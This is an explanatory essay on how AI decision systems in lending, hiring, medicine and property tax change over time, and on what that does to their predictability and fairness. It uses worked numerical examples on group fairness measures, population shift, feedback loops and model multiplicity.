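# Predictability and fairness in AI decision systems that change over time

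## What it means for a changing system to be predictable and fair

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical attention. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether these decisions treat groups and individuals as they should, and have usually done so by testing a model once on a fixed set of data. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, call this the static view and propose studying fairness as something that develops while a system runs.

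AI decision systems usually change while they are in use. Developers retrain them on newer data, suppliers replace parts of them, and this year's applicants differ from last year's. These changes make it hard to predict how a system will treat a person or a group, and a system that passed a fairness check last year may no longer pass it. Predictability and fairness are separate problems, since a system can be predictable and still unfair.

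A decision system is everything that turns an application into an outcome: the data, the model that produces a score or ranking, the threshold that converts the score into a yes or no, and any people who act on the result. Much of the system can lie outside the model. At Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, an analyst translates an employer's vacancy into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) counted seven stages in this process and found no record of how analysts chose their keywords or why they passed over a candidate. A fairness test of TalentClue's software alone would cover two of the seven stages.

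### How systems change

A locked system keeps the same input-output rule after release. The rule can be simple or complex. A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, lists look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers as examples. Locked rules can also last a long time. According to *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), the credit-score models that US mortgage lenders had to use dated from the early 2000s and stayed in force until 2022.

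An adaptive system has a decision rule that changes after release. In periodic retraining, developers gather newer cases, fit the model again and replace the old version. In continuous learning, the system takes in new cases as it runs and adjusts itself by a procedure that developers set beforehand. The FDA separates learning from updating even in continuous learning, because the same input can produce a different output only once a new version is in use.

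Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, sorts updating practices by how closely the system is monitored. In conventional updating, a user or an occasional audit finds a fault, and developers then collect data and repair it. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but each update is still a separate operation. In continuous updating, monitoring, data collection and retraining form one ongoing loop.

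Fully continuous learning seems to be the exception. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 interviews with engineers, auditors and researchers from the second half of 2022. It reports that most systems could not learn unaided, so people fed in new data by hand, and that many organisations avoided even that for fear of making a working system worse. The interviews predate the spread of language models, so the proportions may have changed since.

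A supplier can also change a system that its user thinks is fixed. Barcelona Activa has no access to TalentClue's matching logic, so it would struggle to tell whether a ranking changed because TalentClue revised the formula or because the candidates changed. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, describes a similar problem in schools, where suppliers often release new model versions without detailed change logs and the school may neither see nor approve the change. Any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs counts as an update, even a new approval threshold or a reworded prompt (the written instruction given to a language model).

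### Three senses of predictability

The narrowest sense of predictability is repeatability, which means that the same input, entered twice on the same day, gives the same output. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) includes a measure of this for AI reasoning models called "rerun consistency", the probability that another run produces the same answer. A look-up table has a rerun consistency of 1, while a language model that picks its words partly at random may score lower.

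Locking a system does not fully guarantee that the same input will always give the same output. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that a locked algorithm may contain a random element or let the user move the threshold. If airport staff lower the threshold of a locked algorithm that screens for tuberculosis, it will flag more travellers even though the model has not changed.

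A second sense is stability across updates. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters three findings for a patient and receives a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same findings for a later patient whose medical history matches in every relevant respect, and the system returns a different diagnosis. This can happen even if each version always gives the same output for the same input, and the newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily better.

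The widest sense of predictability concerns groups, and whether anyone can forecast their approval rates for next year. Cano and colleagues reduce the question to a series of coin tosses, where heads might stand for an approval and the coin's bias may change from one toss to the next. A single running average is enough to track the past, but forecasting the long-run average requires some assumption about how the bias changes. If the first thousand tosses all land tails, the coin may land tails for ever, or the process may switch to an all-heads coin at toss 1,001. No monitor can tell these two cases apart from the record, so none can give an estimate of the long-run rate that is reliable in both. If the same unchanged coin produces every toss, a monitor can make sound estimates at any horizon.

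A lender may therefore know exactly how its model treats every possible application and still be unable to say what share of a group it will approve next year, because that share depends on who applies.

### Measuring fairness between groups

To illustrate the measures, suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. Of these applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay a loan, so the groups' base rates (the share who would repay) are 60% and 40%. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

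| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approvals among them | 480 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Approvals among them | 80 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| All approvals | 560 (56%) | 440 (44%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 73% |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 56% minus 44%, or 12 percentage points. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. The true-positive-rate gap is the same difference among qualified applicants, meaning those who would repay, and the false-positive-rate gap is the difference among unqualified applicants. Both of these gaps are zero for this lender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds as requiring both to be zero, and equal opportunity as requiring only the true-positive-rate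 gap to be zero.

The lender therefore has equal error rates across groups but unequal approval rates, which is hard to avoid when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is the true-positive rate times the base rate, plus the false-positive rate times one minus the base rate. When the error rates match across groups, the gap in approval rates equals the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates multiplied by the difference in base rates, here 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The gap vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves good and bad risks at the same rate, which makes it no better than random selection. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same result and gives a mortgage example with base rates of 33% and 10%. One of its invented classifiers satisfies both criteria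 by selecting 30% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups.

Researchers disagree about which measure should count. Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. It allows careless selection, because the lender could close its gap by approving 120 more people in group B even if all of them would default. It also rules out a perfect model, which would approve exactly those who repay and so produce a gap of 20 points, larger than the present one. In its favour, Bargh and colleagues point out that anyone can compute selection rates without knowing who would have repaid, which helps to explain why many legal frameworks rely on them. A common American benchmark treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's as a sign of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 44 to 56, or 0.79, so a model can have identical error rates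 in both groups and still fall below the benchmark.

A model's scores are calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the outcome occurs. In an example from the FDA's glossary, of 100 patients who each receive a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 have it. Calibration within groups requires this match in each group separately. The lender's "approve" fails this test if anyone reads it as a probability of repayment, because approved applicants repay 86% of the time in group A and 73% in group B.

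Improving the model removes the conflict only if prediction becomes perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be both calibrated within groups and balanced between them only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Balance means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. To see why, let *y* be the average score of those in a group who would repay, *x* the average score of those who would not, and *p* the group's base rate. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the equation holds for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. Scores that approximately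 satisfy the conditions likewise require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### Treating like cases alike

None of these measures protects a particular applicant. The lender could hit its 80% by drawing lots among those who would repay, so two people with identical finances could get different answers. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment. Formally, a model assigns each person a distribution over outcomes, and the distance between two people's distributions may not exceed the distance between the people. The protection this gives depends on how the distance between people is measured. Dwork and colleagues concede that finding such a measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

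Their definition does not account for when decisions are made. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) offers two versions that do. Fairness-across-time requires similar people to receive similar decisions whenever they apply. Fairness-in-hindsight compares new applicants only with earlier ones. Each must be treated at least about as well as similar people were before, but later applicants may be treated better.

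The difference matters to any system that learns. Suppose a bank in a new market knows only its applicants' ages and does not yet know whether the young or the old default more. Under fairness-across-time, the amount it lends to its first 18-year-old fixes the amount for every later one, so it repeats an early mistake forever. Under fairness-in-hindsight, the bank can start with small loans to everybody and raise them for some ages as it learns. It learns slowly, though, because small loans rarely default. The weaker rule also does nothing for an early applicant who sees a nearly identical one receive far more a year later. But a bank that learns can hardly satisfy fairness-across-time.

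### What a finding of fairness is tied to

A fairness finding applies to one version of a system, one population, one period and one measure. In the lender example, the same decisions produce a gap of zero or 12 points, depending on the measure. Updating the system can matter just as much. If an update cuts approvals among group B's good risks from 80% to 70%, it opens a 10-point gap in true positive rates, and the earlier finding then holds only for the version that was replaced.

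A fairness result for one population may not hold for another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), on audits of decisions across a city, treats a threshold borrowed from another population as evidence that needs its own justification. A result for a whole population can also hide differences within it. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found overall outcomes for men and women statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs the agency shortlisted women at 0.79 times the men's rate. An audit's result can also depend on the year it covers, since the agency's gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

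The clearest case is property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The tax is fair when homes of equal market value receive equal assessments, but the county had long over-assessed its cheaper homes. A new assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu estimates that it removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago and had no detectable effect on it in either set of suburbs. The same office used the same algorithm in all three areas, but the northern suburbs had less distortion to correct. In the southern suburbs, prices had risen fastest in cheap neighbourhoods while assessments stayed the same, which had already corrected part of the unfairness before the model arrived. An auditor who saw only one of the three deployments could have credited or blamed the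 algorithm for the effects of changing house prices.

Copies of a system can also come to differ from one another. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish diachronic evolution (change in one system over time) from synchronic variation (differences between copies at different sites at the same time). Synchronic variation arises when each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's own patients, so that the same data produce different results at different hospitals. One copy may then have a bias that another lacks. If a lender had ten branches that each retrained their copy every quarter, it would produce forty versions a year, and auditing one would not show whether the others were fair. Pooling what the copies learn can keep them identical, but Hatherley and Sparrow warn that a uniform model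 may serve the dominant group well and others badly.

Locking a rule does not make it fair. If a bank refuses every applicant from certain postcodes, its decisions are repeatable and stay stable until someone changes the rule, but this is redlining, one of the practices that Dwork and colleagues designed their definition to forbid. Cook County's earlier method also had a simple core, a linear regression for each township, with extensive manual adjustments on top. Liu explains that applying the same coefficients to every home in a township pulled estimates towards the middle and so overvalued cheap homes year after year. In Chicago, the more complex model that replaced it cut the average error from 40% to 28%.

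## How a fair rule becomes unfair when the population changes

A lender's model can pass a fairness check and, without being changed, treat one group worse a year later because the applicants have changed. A population shift is a change, after the check, in who applies or in how their features relate to the outcome. Some shifts have causes outside the system, such as a recession that hits one region harder than another. The system's own decisions cause other shifts, since a loan or a refusal changes the applicant's finances.

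### Shifts that come from outside

*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural networks perform as their data age, distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with the same features are as likely to repay as before. In label shift, the share of people who would repay changes. In concept drift, the relation between features and outcome changes, so the same application can be a good risk one year and a bad one the next. Real populations often change in several of these ways at once.

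The cases below use the invented lender from the previous section. Its base rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B, and its model approves 80% of good risks and 20% of bad ones in both groups. In each case, the model and group A stay the same.

Suppose first that a large employer closes, and now only 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay. The model approves 80% of those 300 (240 people) and 20% of the other 700 (140 people). Group B's approval rate falls from 44% to 38%, and the selection-rate gap grows from 12 to 18 percentage points. Both error-rate gaps stay at zero. The ratio of the two approval rates drops from 0.79 to 0.68, further below the American four-fifths benchmark, and the share of approved group B applicants who repay falls from 73% to 63%.

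Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this pattern is general. They assume that within each group, the proportion of people who would repay changes, but the mix of features stays the same among those who would repay and among those who would not. Any fixed threshold then keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates in each group, so a system that satisfied equalized odds still does. Each group's approval rate changes linearly with its base rate. The lender's slope is 0.6 (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate), so a ten-point fall in the base rate lowers the approval rate by six points.

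Even if the lender had closed the selection-rate gap beforehand, it would have reopened when group B's base rate fell. Suppose the lender had lowered group B's threshold until it approved 560 people, as in group A. Those 560 would have included 368 good risks (92% of the group's good risks) and 192 bad ones (32% of its bad risks). Once the base rate falls to 30%, the same threshold approves only 50% of group B, opening a six-point gap. Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can persist through a change in base rates only if the model is no better than chance or the groups' base rates move in one particular proportion. Here, group A's base rate would also have to fall by ten points.

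They therefore prefer error-rate measures where unequal shocks are likely. But an error-rate measure does not show that sixty fewer people in group B get a loan after the closure.

The theorem also assumes that the mix of features among good risks stays the same. Suppose the model approves 90% of qualified salaried applicants and 50% of qualified self-employed ones, perhaps because irregular income went with default in its training data. When the lender ran its check, 75% of the qualified applicants in each group had salaries, so both groups had a true-positive rate of 80% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%). A year later, the salaried share of group B's qualified applicants has fallen to 50%, and the group's true-positive rate has fallen to 70%. This can happen without anyone in group B becoming a worse risk. If salaried and self-employed applicants in the group repay equally often, its base rate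 is still 40%. The model treated qualified self-employed people badly from the start, but the check didn't reveal this because the qualified applicants in both groups had the same mix of jobs.

Concept drift can change a model's error rates without changing whom it approves. Suppose the same people in group B apply with the same features, and the model approves the same 440. But a slump in one industry has turned 60 of the approved applicants from good risks into bad ones, and a boom in another has turned 60 of the rejected applicants from bad risks into good ones. The approval rate and the base rate are unchanged, but the model now approves 65% of good risks (260 of 400) and 30% of bad ones (180 of 600).

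| Group B | At the check | Fewer would repay | More are self-employed | Different people would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 44% | 38% | 40% | 44% |
| Selection-rate gap (A minus B) | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| True-positive-rate gap | 0 | 0 | 10 points | 15 points |
| False-positive-rate gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 points |

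(The self-employment column assumes that the model approves 20% of bad risks in both kinds of job.)

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give conditions under which each gap carries over to a new population. The selection-rate gap carries over if each group's mix of features stays the same. The error-rate gaps carry over if, within each group, the mix stays the same among qualified members and among unqualified members. A lender therefore needs to know which kind of shift has occurred to tell whether its fairness result still holds.

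A lender cannot tell from approval rates alone whether a group has become riskier or the model has started making more mistakes about it. Under their assumption, Asiaee and Aryan can estimate a group's new base rate without waiting for anyone to repay. The simplest version of the calculation subtracts the false-positive rate from the new approval rate and divides by the slope. With approvals at 38%, this gives (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.6, or 30%, which is correct. In the self-employment case, where approvals are 40%, it gives 33%, although the true base rate is still 40%. The lender would conclude that group B had become riskier, when its model had started to reject more of the group's applicants who would have repaid. Repayment records could expose the mistake, but they arrive months or years later and never cover rejected applicants.

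### What happens to fairness across years and places

How much a model's fairness changes in practice depends a good deal on whether the population differs over time or between places. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from US census surveys covering every state from 2014 to 2018. In their main task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they trained models on one state and tested them on the other 49, the gap between Black and white people's rates of favourable predictions varied widely between states. A model adjusted to reach demographic parity in one state could violate it in another.

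Change over time had a quite different effect. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell a little, but the gap between groups barely changed, and models that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. They called this somewhat surprising and left the reason as an open question.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) reports that, in the same surveys, the features were much more likely to differ between states, while mostly the outcome shifted between years. A change in base rates widens a selection-rate gap only if it affects the groups unequally, so the gap would hardly have moved if incomes rose by similar amounts among Black and white people. The period also contains no recession, so it is a mild test.

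*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer and less stable period, with less reassuring results. It used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then applied the unchanged models to every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The population changed a fair amount in that time. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, and the pandemic disrupted all three outcome rates in 2020.

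At the start, the models classified women more accurately than men, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points depending on the outcome. Some of this gap is expected when complications are rarer among women and the same threshold applies to everyone. The gap widened in all three models over the ten years. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients, while race gaps in the readmission model stayed steady even though its overall accuracy fell.

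The pneumonia model also shows that a gap between groups can narrow without predictions improving for either group. Davis and colleagues found that the model's predicted probabilities stayed about as reliable for women but became less reliable for men. This narrowed the calibration gap between the sexes, so the model became fairer by that measure. Over the same years, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew.

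The hospital study used real patients' data, but its models ran only on past records, so their predictions cannot have caused the changes. The study was exploratory and tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests. Its result does not contradict the census study, which covered half as many years and measured gaps in favourable predictions rather than accuracy and calibration. Together, the two studies suggest that fairness can hold for several years in calm conditions, but that a lender would be unwise to count on it for ten.

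Moving a model to a new place can make it less fair. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using about 12,000 cases from 17 clinics in two US states. On other US cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so an auditor could reasonably have called it fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

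When they looked for the cause, they found differences in the patients, their conditions and the photographs. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the United States. Among older women, eczema and psoriasis were less common in Colombia, and some other conditions were more common. For one condition, older women's cases typically included five images in Colombia and three in the United States. None of the requirements for applying a fairness result to a new population were met, so the American test result did not guarantee fairness in Colombia.

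In a second, subtler case, a model that predicted long stays in intensive care had an age gap of about seven points in both general and cardiac units. Yet patients aged 45 to 64 did worse than others in the general units and better than others in the cardiac ones. Anyone who tracked only the size of the gap would have missed that the disadvantaged group had changed.

Choosing the model that is fairest at its training site is a poor way to get one that is fair at another site. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, they compared the models' fairness in Boston with their fairness on X-rays from other hospitals. Accuracy carried over well in every combination. Fairness carried over well in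 some, with a correlation between Boston and the other hospitals as high as 0.98. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be among the less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak.

### When decisions change the applicants

In all these cases, the population would have changed whatever the model decided. But a lender's decisions also affect its future applicants. Approved borrowers build up their credit records by repaying or damage them by defaulting, and they may apply again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the people or data it later evaluates.

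Perdomo and colleagues gave such loops a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary machine learning treats the population as fixed, so developers choose the model with the smallest error on past data and expect about the same error in use. In performative prediction, the population depends on which model is in use, and nobody can observe that population until the model is running. A model can therefore be the best available for today's applicants but work poorly on the applicants that result from its use. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the population that results from its use would yield the same model, but a stable model is not necessarily good or fair.

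Lydia Liu and colleagues applied the idea to fair lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, applicants with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and a rejected applicant's score stays the same. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a version in which repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, the same ratio as in the original.

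With these numbers, borrowers and lenders have different break-even points. A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds two-thirds, where the expected gain (2/3 × 75) equals the expected loss (1/3 × 150). If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, as in most of the simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender makes money on average only when the chance of repayment exceeds five-sixths. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call people between these two thresholds investment candidates, since lending to them loses money but improves their scores on average. Below two-thirds, a loan on average loses the lender money and lowers the borrower's score.

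The model therefore shows exactly when equal treatment does harm. Suppose the invented lender closes its original 12-point gap by approving the 120 extra people in group B described above, of whom 48 repay and 72 default. Suppose also that the best 40 of them have a 70% chance of repaying. Of these 40, 28 repay and gain 2,100 points between them, while 12 default and lose 1,800. If the lender stopped there, the average score across group B's 1,000 applicants would rise by 0.3 points. Among the other 80, only 20 repay and 60 default, for a net loss of 7,500 points. Approving all 120 to reach full parity therefore lowers the group's average score by 7.2 points compared with making no extra loans.

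A lender that cares only about profit avoids this because it makes no loan that is expected to lower the borrower's score. But it may leave the gap between the groups unchanged. According to Jabbari and Wang's summary of the 2018 work, enforcing either demographic parity or equal opportunity can make disparities worse, sometimes worse than they would be under profit-seeking alone.

The finding is a theorem about a simplified model. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, note that it follows the population for only one step of feedback. It also measures a borrower's welfare only by credit score, although a person who defaults on a loan that paid for an operation may be better off than one who never got the loan. In the model, a fairness rule need not do harm, because the outcome depends on how far the rule lowers the credit-score threshold.

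### When a fairer policy also costs the lender less

Valdrighi and colleagues use the same lending model to study the lender's interests. On past data, making a policy fairer usually increases the lender's losses, so they consider a range of policies that trade off the two goals. Each policy has a fairness weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the lender only minimises its losses, and at 1 it only maximises fairness. Every policy in the range is efficient on past data, meaning that no policy can do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. They then apply each policy, update everyone's score, and evaluate the policy again on the population it has produced. A fairer policy dominates a less fair one if, after this change, it is at least as good on both goals and better on one.

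Under certain conditions, every fairness weight below some positive level is provably dominated. Ignoring fairness, or giving it only a little weight, is then a mistake even from the lender's point of view. The main condition is that approving a disadvantaged applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point must, on average, leave that person in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in after a rejection.

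With the five-to-one costs, five out of six applicants at the break-even point repay and earn the lender one unit each, and one defaults and costs it five, so the lender neither gains nor loses by approving them. When they apply again, the five who repaid have higher scores and are now profitable customers. The one who defaulted has a lower score, so the lender rejects that applicant and loses nothing more. Had the lender rejected all six the first time, their scores would have stayed the same or fallen, and it would still have nothing to gain from them. Approving applicants at the break-even point therefore costs the lender nothing now and earns it money later. Approving applicants slightly below that point loses a little now, but the later gain outweighs the loss. If the lender counts only the results of loans it makes, the main condition holds whenever repayment raises scores at all.

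The result above also depends on how the lender defines fairness. It holds for Rawlsian fairness, which tries to lower the rejection rate of the worse-off group and never reduces anybody's approval rate. Egalitarian fairness tries to shrink the gap between the groups' rejection rates (the selection-rate gap), and the lender can do that by rejecting more people in the better-off group. The argument then reverses for that group, because the lender turns away people who would have become better customers. Dominance now also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not end up ahead.

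The authors tested this in a simulation with 500,000 applicants, drawn from credit-score data that the US Federal Reserve compiled in 2007. Black people made up 12% of the population and white people 88%. The score distributions and repayment rates came from real data, while the authors chose the size of the score changes, including a loss of 50 points after a rejection. Under Rawlsian fairness, the lender's later losses fell as it lowered the threshold for Black applicants, up to a point. The larger the reward for repaying, the more fairness it paid to adopt:

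| Points gained by repaying (default costs 150) | Fairness weights below this level are dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

A lender that ignored fairness would have set that threshold at about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change in any of the three runs. Egalitarian fairness, however, raised it from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the cost of rejecting them far exceeded the gain, and the lender then did best by ignoring fairness.

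A lender's results can improve while its borrowers become worse off. In one run, borrowers' scores could not rise, and a default lowered them by 150 points. The lender was judged by its accuracy, which counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as an error. As the fairness weight rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their scores fell. In the next round, the lender correctly rejected more of them as bad risks, which improved its accuracy. A bank that judged its fairness programme by accuracy could therefore record a success while making its customers less creditworthy.

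This result is compatible with the 2018 one because in both, the effect of lowering the loan threshold depends on how far it moves. A loan tends to help people just below the lender's break-even point and hurt people far below it. The newer result rests on the generous assumption that borrowers return to the same lender. If those who repay take their better scores to a competitor, the competitor benefits from an improvement the first lender paid for. The theorem covers one round of feedback, and the simulation contains no observations of what real borrowers did after a loan. Both use separate thresholds for each group, which the law may restrict in lending.

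Jabbari and Wang study lending over many rounds. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores end up close together, and they define the price of fairness as the share of its best possible profit that the lender gives up to use a fair policy. They prove that over a single round this price can be almost all of the profit, even when the two groups start with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds, simple policies that first invest in raising scores keep the price low. A lender that looked only at its first-year profit could therefore reject a fair policy that would have cost it little in the long run.

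### How a successful risk score misleads its successor

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome itself. Hospitals calculate risk scores so that doctors can prevent the harm the scores predict. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when developers then train a new score on records made after doctors began using the old one.

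One example is a score for the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose a certain drug raises that risk, and the first score reflects this. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of those patients need emergency care. The developers then fit a new model, using the patients' features at the time of scoring and the outcomes that followed. In these records, people who were on the drug were admitted no more often than others, because their doctors had stopped it. The new model therefore assigns the drug little added risk. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors lose the warning and leave patients on the drug.

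The first score estimates the risk for a patient with given features when no score is in use. The second estimates the risk for such a patient when doctors have seen the first score and acted on it. Each is correct under its own conditions, but once the second score replaces the first, doctors no longer see the first score or act on it, as the second score assumes they do. Once every patient receives a score, nobody can observe what would have happened without one.

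An invented example shows the effect of repeated replacement. Suppose a patient's risk without help is 60%, and doctors' efforts reduce it by half the current score. The first score is 60%, so doctors cut the risk by 30 points and the second score is 30%. Doctors then do less, so the risk rises to 45%, which becomes the third score. The next scores are 37.5% and about 41%, and they eventually settle at 40%. If doctors instead reduce the risk by the full score, the scores alternate between 60% and 0% without settling, and in every other period a high-risk patient gets no help.

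Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns are general in their model. A higher score always leads to more help and so to a lower next score, so there is exactly one value at which a score is still accurate after doctors act on it. If a change in the current score produces a smaller change in the next one, and does so consistently enough, the scores settle at that value. If a change near that value produces a change at least as large, the scores eventually alternate between two values. Which of these happens depends partly on how effective the doctors' response is, so a score that prompts strong action is more likely to become unstable. Even when the scores settle, they do not generally lead to the best use of limited medical resources.

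They also prove by counterexample that a better method of fitting models can lead to worse performance in use. A hospital might then reject a sound improvement because the old score had already changed the patients. All of these results are theorems and worked cases, with no field measurements. The results assume that developers ignore older data and that each round brings new patients from the same population. The result on settling and swinging also assumes that every score is a perfect estimate for its conditions.

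To address this problem, developers can model the doctors' interventions explicitly, test interventions under controlled conditions, or keep a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom doctors see no score. A hold-out set provides data on risk that the score hasn't affected, but it withholds from some patients a warning that might help them. Developers can also keep the old scores and add the new one, so that doctors act on each in turn. In a simplified version of the model, this can bring everybody towards the same level of risk, but under other reasonable assumptions the scores behave chaotically.

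Liley and colleagues' argument has a consequence for fairness, although they do not compare groups of patients. Suppose two groups have the same 60% risk, but doctors can easily help patients in group A and can do little for those in group B. After one round, group A's recorded risk is 30% and group B's is still 60%. A new model that can tell the groups apart will give group A lower scores. If the hospital then helps the patients with the highest scores, group A loses the care that had kept its risk low, although its underlying need is the same as group B's. An auditor who compared the new scores with the recorded outcomes would find them perfectly calibrated in both groups.

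## Why equally accurate models decide differently about the same person

Even if the applicants stay the same, a person's result can depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender happened to train. The invented lender's model is right about 80% of its 2,000 applicants and wrong about 400. Another model fitted to the same records could also be wrong about 400, but about different people. If the two sets of mistakes did not overlap, the models would disagree about 800 applicants, and the lender would have no reason based on accuracy to prefer either one. Model multiplicity means that many models have about the same accuracy but decide differently about particular people.

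### How the same records produce different models

A lender learns from a limited number of past borrowers. If it had happened to have a slightly different set of borrowers from the same population, its model would have given slightly different weight to income or length of employment. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

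Training also adds randomness. Many methods start from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, so two runs on the same records with different seeds can produce different models. Developers also choose the features, the kind of model and the exact outcome to predict, often from several defensible options. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that models can still differ after developers have fixed all these choices, because noise in the data and randomness in training remain.

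Such differences change a decision only when they move a score across the threshold. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 70%, and a new random seed typically moves a score by three percentage points. Almost every version of the model would approve an applicant at 90%, but some would reject an applicant at 71%.

Differences in how a computer does the arithmetic can change a decision even when the model stays the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used one fixed, trained language model to classify 204,204 public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With standard precision, every decision was the same on three different chips. A faster setting that rounds numbers more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Of the people whose decision changed on either chip, only 38% had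 it change on both.

Those numbers are tiny, but heavier rounding had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a bigger model in compressed 8-bit form, the share of people it selected in the employment task rose from 45% to 54%. Its selection-rate gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below their 5-point tolerance. But the compressed version failed the same test when they made both versions select the same number of people, so they do not conclude that it is fairer.

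### Measuring how much a decision depends on the model

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this dependence with self-consistency, the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on resampled data give a person the same decision. To estimate it, they draw records at random from the training set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size. They fit a model to it and repeat the process *B* times. If *B*₀ models reject a person and *B*₁ approve, then

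self-consistency = 1 − 2·*B*₀·*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

If *B*₀ of *B* models make one decision about a person and *B*₁ make the other, there are *B*(*B* − 1) ways to draw one model and then another, and the two disagree in 2·*B*₀·*B*₁ of them. Self-consistency is the share of draws in which they agree. With 100 models, a 90 to 10 split gives 1 − 1,800/9,900, or about 0.82. An even split gives about 0.50, so picking one model to decide about that person is like tossing a coin. A unanimous vote gives 1. The formula does not use the true outcome, so models can have a self-consistency of 1 for someone and all be wrong.

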